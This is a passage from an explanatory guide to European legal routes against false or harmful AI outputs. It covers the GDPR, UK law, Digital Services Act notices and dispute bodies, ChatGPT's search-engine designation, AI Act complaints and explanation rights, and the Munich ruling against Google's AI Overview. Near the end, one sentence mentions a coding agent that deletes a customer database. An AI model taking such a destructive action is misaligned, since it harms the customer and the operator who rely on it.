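The third change would narrow the definition of personal data for organisations that can't identify the person concerned. This could strengthen the argument that a model holds no personal data, though it would make little difference to an answer that names someone. The national governments have rejected the change. Their position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the current definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

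The UK kept the rights to access, rectification, erasure and restriction after leaving the EU, along with the one-month deadline. Its own regulator handles complaints and does not pass them to Ireland. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Companies no longer need a contract, a special law or consent to make most of these decisions, but stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to learn about a significant automated decision, comment on it, have a human review it and contest it.

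Since June 2026, organisations in the UK must also give people a way to complain directly to them about the use of their data. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and then respond without undue delay. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the final answer.

### Companies have no such rights

The GDPR protects individuals, so a company can't use it to get a false statement about its products, finances or legal record corrected. A German solar company in Wolf River's position could not demand access, rectification or restriction, even if it were losing customers. The same limit applies to charities and political parties.

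A sole trader can usually rely on the GDPR because information about the business is also information about its owner. A company's director can object only to what a chatbot's answer says about them personally. Austria is a partial exception because its constitutional right to data protection also covers companies. Nobody seems to have used that right against a chatbot.

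## Using the Digital Services Act

A company that can't use the GDPR against a false statement may be able to use the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online services handle illegal content. It lets any person or organisation report such content, whether or not they use the service. A German solar company or its chief executive could report a false post that was driving away customers.

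The DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU, even if the company providing them is based elsewhere. It does not yet apply in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), so Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not have relied on it in Trondheim.

The content must also be illegal, not just wrong. Illegal content means information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. This can include defamation and breaches of data protection law. A false claim that someone is a convicted criminal would often qualify, but the wrong opening hours for a shop usually would not.

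Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for content that users upload. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information public at the user's request, as Facebook and TikTok do. Articles 16 and 17 of the DSA apply to all hosting services, while Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms. An AI answer may fall outside all four because the company's own model writes it.

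### From a notice to the national coordinator

| Step | Who can use it | Time limit | Does the outcome bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a hosting service (Article 16) | Anyone | A receipt and a decision "without undue delay" | The company makes the decision itself |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The user whose content or account the company restricted | No later than the date of the restriction | It only explains the company's decision |
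| Internal complaint to an online platform (Article 20) | Users, and anyone who sent a notice | At least six months to complain, then a decision "without undue delay" | The platform must reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be unfounded |
| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | Users, and anyone who sent a notice | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | No |
| Complaint to the national coordinator (Article 53) | Users of the service, or an organisation acting for them | None | The authority in charge can order the company to stop breaching the DSA and can fine it |

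A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address and include the sender's name and email. The sender must also confirm that they believe the notice is accurate and complete.

Detail in a notice matters because hosting services are normally not liable for what users post until they know it is illegal. A notice counts as giving them this knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The company can then lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act quickly. Writing only "this post is defamatory" is unlikely to be enough. If a post falsely says that a regulator is suing a firm, the firm could quote the claim, name the law it breaks and attach a letter from the regulator confirming that there is no case.

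Article 17 entitles the user whose post the company removed to a statement of reasons. The company must tell the person who sent the notice what it decided and how to challenge the decision, but that person is entitled to a reasoned decision only if they file an internal complaint. The statement sent to the user may name the person who sent the notice if this is strictly necessary. Someone who fears retaliation should know this before sending a notice.

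Internal complaints are free, and platforms can't leave the decision to software alone. Small companies are exempt from this step and the next one unless their platform is very large.

The person can then take the dispute to any out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation that a national authority has certified to review platform decisions. The body must charge them nothing or only a nominal fee. The wording of Article 21 seems to allow people to use one without first making an internal complaint. The platform must take part in good faith but can reject the result. A person who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. They can also go to court at any stage.

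Each EU country also has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA. A complaint to the coordinator must be about a breach of the DSA, such as ignoring notices, so the coordinator may never decide whether a statement is false. Where appropriate, the coordinator passes the complaint to the coordinator in the country where the company has its main EU office. For OpenAI, this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

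Only people who use a service can complain about it to a coordinator, which could exclude someone who is affected but doesn't use it. The DSA's definition of a user is broad and includes anyone who uses a service to seek information, so searching for their own name on Google or asking ChatGPT about themselves would probably be enough. Complaints may achieve little, however. Germany's coordinator acted on only 1.3% of those it received in its first year, according to PPC Land. Users can also claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA.

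Contacting a trusted flagger may help, because platforms must give priority to its notices. Trusted flaggers are organisations that a coordinator has recognised as experts on a type of illegal content. People who report many versions of the same AI error should include evidence in every notice, because platforms have to suspend those who frequently send clearly unfounded notices.

### Which AI outputs the procedure covers

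No regulator or EU court appears to have decided how these steps apply to each kind of AI output. The table shows what seems most likely from the text of the DSA.

| Output | Right to send a notice and get a decision? | Right to an internal complaint and a dispute body? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's post that repeats AI text | Yes | Yes |
| A post by the social network's own chatbot | Unclear | Unclear |
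| An AI Overview | Probably not | Probably not |
| A private chatbot answer | Probably not | Probably not |
| A shared chatbot page | Probably | Probably not |
| A public custom chatbot | Yes, for what its creator wrote | Probably, for what its creator wrote |

When someone copies a chatbot's answer into their own post on a social network, they have provided the text, so the normal procedure applies. One example is the image of Meta's AI text that Robby Starbuck found on X. The same should be true if an outside company runs a chatbot through an ordinary account.

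It is less clear whether the notice procedure covers posts written by the social network's own chatbot, such as Grok on X. X could argue that it doesn't, because a user may have asked the question but nobody other than X provided the answer. But X would then struggle to claim the DSA's liability protection for hosting services, which covers only information from users and excludes users acting under the company's authority or control. Someone harmed by such a post can still report it with X's ordinary tools, since the post has a fixed address and X can delete it.

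AI Overviews appear in Google's search engine. The DSA defines search engines but doesn't say whether they are hosting services. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that they are, because they store people's searches to personalise results. It adds that lawmakers rejected a proposal to give search engines their own category.

Even if this is right, it helps little with a false AI Overview. The user provides the search query, but Google's system writes the answer, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's output is not hosted content. The Munich court that ruled against Google also held that hosting protection does not cover AI Overviews. A firm can still use Google's legal removal form, but it probably can't take a refusal to a dispute body, because showing results does not by itself make a search engine an online platform.

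**A private chatbot answer.** An earlier legal paper that Lorente and Gardhouse discuss argues that chatbot users request information but don't provide it. It cites a 2011 EU court ruling that a company can lose its status as a host by promoting users' content, and reasons that writing the content goes further than promoting it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide their prompts, which ChatGPT stores as part of the conversation. Their argument would cover a false accusation typed by the user, but not one that ChatGPT invented in its reply.

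An affected outsider could also argue that Article 16 lets them send OpenAI notices about ChatGPT's answers. The article covers illegal "items of information" on a hosting service and does not repeat the requirement that a user provided them. If ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts, OpenAI might have to accept notices about its answers too. But OpenAI could respond that writing answers is a service outside the DSA's categories, so the DSA does not apply to it. The outsider would also need to identify where the answer is, which is difficult if it exists only in a stranger's chat history.

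**A shared chatbot page** is a better case for a notice. The page has an exact address, a user asked OpenAI to store it, and the prompts on it are the user's own. Arguably, the user also provides the chatbot's answers by choosing to share them.

Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT's shared pages are not yet public enough to make it an online platform, because people need the link and can't find the pages in a directory inside ChatGPT. On this view, the outsider could send a notice but could not go to a dispute body, even if someone had posted the link on a busy forum. That forum may itself be an online platform, so the outsider should report the post there too. Meta has begun letting people publish their conversations with its chatbot, which could bring that service under the stricter rules.

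Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up by writing instructions and uploading files. Their creators can list them publicly, and Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that this makes ChatGPT an online platform in most cases. If a creator's instructions contain a false claim about a firm, the firm should be able to use the whole procedure. If the model generates the false claim itself, the firm has the same problem as with a private answer.

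Removing a shared page also doesn't correct the model. Another user could get the same false answer the next day, and the outsider would need to submit a new notice.

### What ChatGPT's new status changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had by then declared 159.1 million users. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in the category.

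The stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* and Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) give January 2027. These dates are compatible if OpenAI received the decision on the day of the announcement or soon after. An early report, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), gave the end of November, which doesn't fit the four-month rule.

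OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission will supervise compliance with the Irish coordinator. The designation may also give the Commission's AI Office powers under the EU's AI Act.

None of these duties gives people a right to have false statements about themselves corrected. Articles 20 and 21 still apply only to online platforms, so the designation doesn't give people a right to complain internally or go to a dispute body. OpenAI could meet its duty on systemic risk by reducing the overall rate of false accusations, even if ChatGPT kept calling one particular man a murderer.

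The Act benefits affected outsiders indirectly. OpenAI must assess risks that include the spread of illegal content and harm to private life and data protection, so false accusations are relevant if they are common enough. Evidence from many people is likely to be more persuasive than one complaint. A consumer group could collect dated examples and send them to the Commission and the Irish coordinator.

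Researchers could also use their access to measure how often ChatGPT makes false statements about private individuals, which nobody seems to have done. Tech Policy Press notes that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers who want non-public data need official approval, and their work must be about systemic risks, so someone seeking evidence for their own case can't use this route.

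#### Does the designation cover ordinary conversations?

On the narrowest reading, the Digital Services Act covers only answers for which ChatGPT searches the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. A false biography that ChatGPT wrote without searching could also fall outside the rules.

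According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI must assess the risks of its search service and "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking functions, not for private messaging.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it isn't searching the web. They compare answering from what a model learned in training to looking something up in an index. They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. It does so automatically, which makes it hard to separate users of the two functions. The comparison is convincing for a fact that the model has learned, but much weaker for an invented criminal conviction, because there was no such fact to look up.

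Other lawyers doubt that the DSA fits chatbots at all. The law professor Joan Barata said in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to belong in any of the law's three main categories. These are hosting services, "mere conduit" services, which pass data along, and "caching" services, which store it briefly to speed up delivery. The Commission has since rejected the claim that ChatGPT is outside the DSA, but it hasn't said which category ChatGPT's answers belong in.

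That choice would affect a court case as well as a complaint. According to Stan, calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that its answers came from someone else and helped OpenAI avoid liability for them. This probably overstates the label's effect, since the protection from liability covers only information that users provide, whatever the Commission calls the service. Still, if an AI answer counts as hosted content, people harmed by it gain the right to a decision on their notice, but OpenAI is protected until it knows about the error. If the answer counts as OpenAI's own content, the people harmed lose the notice procedure but can argue that OpenAI is responsible from the start.

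Enforcement is also likely to be slow. The Commission designated the online shop Temu in May 2024, opened a case five months later and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. If a case against OpenAI took as long, a fine would come around August 2028.

### How often complaints succeed

Platforms and dispute bodies publish far more figures than AI companies do. The largest figures are in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, covers its work from April 2025 to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report*. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues for the DSA Observatory, a research project, compares several dispute bodies. Some of its authors work for User Rights, a German dispute body whose results feature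 heavily in the comparison.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, since the DSA began to apply | 165 million decisions that users challenged within the platforms | Platforms reversed about 30% |
| European Commission, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | Dispute bodies overturned 52% of the closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed cases | 2,907 decisions made after seeing the content | The body overturned 1,714 (59%) |
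| Appeals Centre Europe, default decisions | 7,378 decisions made without the content | The user won every case automatically |
| Eder and colleagues on User Rights, 2025 | All concluded cases | The body found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified |
| Eder and colleagues on User Rights, 2025 | Cases with a full legal review | The platform's assessment failed in 72.1% |

If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can decide in the user's favour without looking at it. These default decisions made up 72% of its decisions and were mostly about suspended accounts. They need to be treated separately because nobody had checked whether the platform was wrong. Counting them as successes would raise the share of decisions in the user's favour from 59% to 88%.

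User Rights has the same problem. In cases where it expected a platform to send restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and almost all of those decisions favoured the person complaining. This helps explain why its overall figure is higher than the figure for full legal reviews.

A person or organisation harmed by someone else's post usually wants the platform to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 disputes about content that a platform had left up, and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. About two-thirds of the disputes were about hate speech. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of those and about 48% of the rest. In the categories closest to a false accusation, it disagreed in 96 of 310 misinformation cases (31%) and 29 of 79 harassment and bullying cases (37%).

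People who report someone else's content may also succeed less often in platforms' internal complaints than the Commission's 30% figure suggests. HateAid's internal complaints succeeded far less often in 2025, though it is only one organisation and reports particular kinds of content. The Commission's figure combines many kinds of decision, including removed posts and closed accounts, and doesn't show how often people who report others' content succeed.

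#### Time and results

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and individual cases took between two weeks and three months. These figures don't include the time the platform spent on the original notice and any internal complaint. If the challenged content is still online, giving the exact link lets the Centre review it even if the platform doesn't send it.

Platforms often do not carry out decisions against them. Three campaign groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions from the Centre on content that platforms had left up, and the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In one case involving AI, a TikTok video used artificial speech to make a real newsreader appear to report on Russian missile launches. The Centre decided in March 2026 or soon afterwards that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

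Outcomes differ widely between platforms. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Some of those recommendations supported the platform. The share of people who got what they had asked for was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

Some platforms correct a decision as soon as the dispute body contacts them. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights and 16 of 165 at CEAH, another dispute body. A dispute can therefore be worth starting even though the body's decision isn't binding, especially against a platform that tends to cooperate.

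The choice of body also affects whether a case is accepted. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received in 2025, about half of them because they fell outside Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbot or search engine. It checks whether a platform followed its own rules and does not accept disputes about illegal content or impersonation. A person who wants a ruling that a post is defamatory under national law would need another body.

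#### Why these figures say little about AI text

Most of the figures describe problems other than false AI statements. In 60% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, users wanted their own account or content back. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own rules rather than the law. A dispute about a false AI statement would often depend on facts that a platform's rules can't settle.

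The remedies also differ in how easily they can be checked. A dispute body can open a link to see whether a platform has deleted a post or restored an account. To check a correction to a chatbot, it would have to run a set of test queries and repeat them after each update. None of the bodies seems to have published a case in which it did this.

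## Complaining under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers AI systems themselves, so complainants don't have to argue about whether a chatbot's answer counts as hosted content. Anyone can complain to a public authority about a breach. But the Act works like product safety law, in that it sets duties for providers and deployers, and authorities check that they comply. A complaint may therefore help an authority decide what to investigate without helping the person who sent it.

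The Act's duties depend on what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or judge whether someone can repay a loan. For chatbots and systems that generate text or images, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

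### What Article 85 promises

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the current text of Article 85. Any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has breached the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. They don't need to have used the system or lost money. A German solar company could complain even though it can't use the GDPR, and so could a consumer group that had collected other people's cases.

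The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures. Under the EU's general rules on product checks, an authority weighs complaints among other factors when it chooses what to inspect, including a company's past record and media reports. Many similar complaints are therefore more likely to lead to an inspection than a single complaint.

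Article 85 sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision on their case, a correction or compensation. A complaint to a data protection authority gives an individual a much stronger position:

| | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | Any person or organisation | An individual, about their own data |
| What the complaint must show | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of the GDPR, which can include inaccurate data |
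| When the authority must give news | The Act sets no time limit | Within three months |
| If the authority does nothing | The Act gives no right to go to court | The person can take the authority to court |
| What the authority can order | Changes to the system, or its removal from the market | Correction or erasure of the person's data |
| Compensation | The Act creates no right to it | A court can award it |

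Lawmakers thought that EU and national law already gave people harmed by AI effective remedies, and meant the Act's complaint process to add to them, according to *Recital 170*, an explanatory note in the Act. That assumption is doubtful for false statements by chatbots, since noyb's two complaints against OpenAI are still undecided.

### The AI Office's complaints tool

The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the Act for many of the best-known AI products. Under Article 75, as amended, it alone supervises two groups of systems:

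- products built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, such as ChatGPT or Gemini
- AI systems inside a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, or that are one themselves, which covers AI Overviews and, since its designation, ChatGPT

National authorities remain responsible for some systems in the first group, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. PPC Land points out that the complaints tool lists fewer exceptions than the Act does, so someone who relies on the tool's description could send a complaint to the wrong place.

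The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If an employer uses ChatGPT to reject applicants, a complaint about the employer goes to a national authority and one about OpenAI goes to the AI Office. Supervision of Microsoft's Copilot could also be split. The AI Office covers Copilot inside Bing, but a national authority seems to be responsible for a separate Copilot app that runs on OpenAI's model.

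The page describing the tool dates from 31 July 2026 in its latest version. According to the European Commission, the complainant fills in a web form with:

- their identity and contact details
- the country where the incident happened
- a detailed description of the alleged breach

They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The form does not cover breaches of national law or other EU laws, so a complaint can't rest only on defamation or a breach of the GDPR. It has to identify a duty in the AI Act and explain how the company broke it. The tool also excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Companies that build products on those models have a separate channel for such complaints, but others affected by the models don't.

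Ordinary complainants can't stay anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to a provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. The Commission promises ordinary complainants only a reference number and a message if the complaint falls outside the AI Office's remit.

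Someone who doesn't want to give their name could ask a campaign group to complain instead. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that public interest organisations may use the complaints tool. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially, but a company under investigation has a right to see parts of the file and may work out who complained.

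The AI Office may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights if the complainant agrees. Agreeing from the start is sensible because many complaints about AI errors will fit another law better.

### What the AI Office can do with a complaint

After a complaint, the AI Office can ask the company for information, inspect its offices in the EU and order access to the AI system, even before it opens a formal investigation. At that stage, it can also order the company to keep any data needed to check compliance. Such an order could help an outsider whose best evidence is in chat logs that the company may soon delete, so the logs are worth mentioning in the complaint. The outsider is unlikely to get a copy for a defamation case, because the AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

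If the AI Office finds a breach, it can order the company to fix it within a set period. It can also fine the company. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a banned practice it is €35 million or 7%. The higher of the two figures applies, except for smaller companies, where the lower one does. If the company ignores the order, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The money goes to the EU budget. The AI Office must also publish the decision and name the company, which could help someone who later goes to court.

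When setting a fine, regulators consider how many people were affected, the damage they suffered and what the company did to reduce it. A complaint that lists losses with their dates is therefore more useful than a general one. These rules also give a company under investigation a reason to correct an error or pay compensation, even though the AI Office can't order it to compensate anyone.

A national authority has a better chance of an answer than a private complainant. If it has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. A private complainant with strong evidence could ask a national authority to do this, though the reply would go to the authority.

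### National authorities and complaint figures

Complaints about other systems go to national market surveillance authorities. Every EU country had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and a country with several also has to name a single contact point. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries:

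| Country | Contact point | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Yes |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Yes |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Yes |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Yes |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Yes |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Pending |
| Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services | Pending |
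| Spain | Artificial Intelligence Surveillance Agency | Pending |

Germany and France had no entry. Other countries may have named a contact since April, and a country with no contact listed may still have a working authority. Lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Neither the AI Office nor any national authority seems to have published how many complaints it has received. Countries must report their fines to the Commission every year, but those reports won't show how many complaints led to no action. It is also early, since the AI Office and national authorities only started enforcing the Act broadly on 2 August 2026, four months ago.

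### A false Overview about a shop

The biggest obstacle for many complainants is that a false statement about someone may not breach any duty in the AI Act. The Act has no general rule that AI systems must produce true statements. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, but search summaries and general chatbots are not normally high-risk.

Suppose an AI Overview states that a bicycle shop in Lyon closed after its owner's conviction for fraud. The shop is open and the owner has no convictions. The complaint belongs with the AI Office, because the Overview is part of Google Search. The owner then has to find a duty that Google has broken:

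| Duty | Does the false Overview breach it? |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Probably not, if Google labels the Overview as AI |
| Put a machine-readable mark on generated text | Only if the mark is missing |
| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Probably not, because an ordinary mistake isn't one of them |
| Make high-risk systems accurate | No, because a search summary is not on the list of high-risk uses |
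| Follow the rules for developers of general-purpose models | Possibly, but the complaints tool excludes them |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties apply to AI systems of every risk level. For generative systems already on the market before August, the marking duty began only on 2 December 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). If the Overview had no mark, the owner could win the complaint and Google could add one, but customers could still read that the shop had closed.

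The amendment also makes the AI Office less likely to look at one shop's case. For AI inside a very large search engine, the amendment's explanatory notes describe the starting point as the yearly risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, which is about risks to society as a whole. The Munich court that ruled against Google remarked that the AI Act offers only a complaint to an authority. The shop owner would do better to send Google a legal removal request and then consider going to court.

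Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The amendment's notes mention notice and action procedures as one possible step.

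Someone shown naked in a fake photo made by a chatbot can therefore complain that the provider ignored earlier reports, and the record of those reports may help prove the breach. The Act has no similar rule for false accusations. If it did, the shop owner's unanswered reports to Google could also be evidence.

### A wrongly rejected job application

The Act is better suited to wrong decisions, at least as written. Suppose a nurse applies to a private hospital in Latvia. The hospital's recruitment software misreads her foreign diploma and scores her as unqualified, so a recruiter rejects her. Annex III of the Act lists software that filters or ranks job applicants as high-risk. The hospital is the deployer, so the nurse would start with the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, Latvia's contact point.

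Once the high-risk duties apply, she could complain that the software is inaccurate or that nobody properly supervises it. If the authority evaluated the system's risks and found a breach, it would have to tell the company to fix the software or take it off the market within 15 working days at most, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The authority could also overrule a supplier that had wrongly decided its software was not high-risk, but none of this would make the hospital reconsider her application.

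These duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which also include credit scoring and education. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. If the nurse complained today about poor accuracy or missing human oversight, the hospital could answer that it has no such duty yet.

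Even in December 2027, the duties may not apply to the software that rejected her. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that was already on the market unless someone significantly changes its design after that date. According to the amendment's notes, the supplier may keep selling new copies of the unchanged model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes, but a private hospital could keep using the old software for longer.

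Some complaints about recruitment could already succeed. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer people's emotions at work, and the ban may cover video interviews that score applicants' emotions. An applicant could also complain if a chatbot interviewed them without making clear that it was AI.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right that they can use directly against the deployer, without going through an authority. It applies when:

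- the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already gives them this right

The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions.

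If the hospital answered, "the software found no valid nursing qualification, and we rejected everyone without one", the nurse would know what to correct. She could send proof of her diploma and ask for a new decision, but Article 86 doesn't oblige the hospital to make one. The article is broader than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in that it also covers decisions a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output. But it gives no right to a human review and sets no deadline for the explanation.

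#### Can people use it today?

The amended dates suggest that people can already use Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the current text of Article 113, which applies the whole Act from 2 August 2026, apart from listed exceptions. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and not among the exceptions, so it has formally applied since that date.

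One objection a hospital could raise is that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so legally no system is high-risk yet. The nurse could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already names recruitment software, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

Article 111 exempts "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2027 from the whole Act, not just the postponed duties, unless the design changes significantly from that date. The Act counts deployers as operators. The exemption covers every recruitment system in use today, so on a literal reading no private employer has to explain a decision under Article 86 yet.

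A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The amendment's notes justify it by providers' need for time to prepare and the cost of new certification, but an employer needs neither extra time nor certification to explain why it rejected someone. No court or authority seems to have decided the question. For now, a rejected applicant probably can't rely on Article 86 alone, but can still mention it in the same letter as the GDPR rights to access and to contest an automated decision, which already apply.

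### Can an outsider trigger an incident report?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
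- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

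These time limits are much tighter than anything in Article 85. Only the provider can file the report, but an outsider can still put the company on notice. If the nurse finds that the software also rejected other applicants with foreign diplomas, she could send her evidence of discrimination to both the hospital and the software supplier and keep proof of the date. It would then be hard for either to claim it didn't know. The hospital would have to pass the information on immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

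A single misread diploma might not qualify as a serious incident, because the error doesn't obviously breach fundamental rights. Discrimination based on ethnic origin would be a much stronger case. The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the false Overview about the shop wouldn't count, however much money the owner lost. A coding agent that deletes a customer database would usually fall outside the duty for the same reason.

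It is also unclear whether the reporting duty applies yet. Like Article 86, it is outside the postponed sections, but the exemption for older systems may prevent it from applying. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates. Once the duty clearly applies, failing to report a serious incident will breach the Act. An outsider who has warned the provider could then complain about that failure under Article 85, using the dated letter as evidence, but may be unable to find out whether the provider filed a report.

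## Going to court for an order or damages

A court can make an AI company pay the person or firm it has harmed, which no authority described so far can do. It can also order the company to stop repeating a false statement and punish it if it disobeys.

Countries differ widely in what an affected outsider has to prove. A German court can issue an injunction without asking whether the company was at fault. American courts rarely forbid a statement before trial, so most US cases seek damages, and the claimant usually has to show that the company was at least careless.

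### The Munich case against Google

A regional court in Munich ruled for two related publishers in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). The parent company runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. Someone searched Google for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, and got an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It linked the shop to other companies and to subscription traps, in which customers sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it, and included advice on what to do after receiving a bill.

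| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | The AI Overview appears |
| 26 January | The same search produces a second text with similar accusations |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyer sends Google a letter and an email. Google replies the same day that it can't process complaints sent to that email address and points to a web form, which the publishers then use |
| 10 February | A search still produces a similar text |
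| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 23 April | The court holds a hearing |
| 28 May | The court issues an injunction |

The injunction came 115 days after the first notice. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to 12 June, when it made international news, but the judgment is dated 28 May.

By then, a newer version of the Overview already included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The publishers therefore had a correction before the ruling, but nothing to stop the old claims from coming back.

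#### Whose statement was it?

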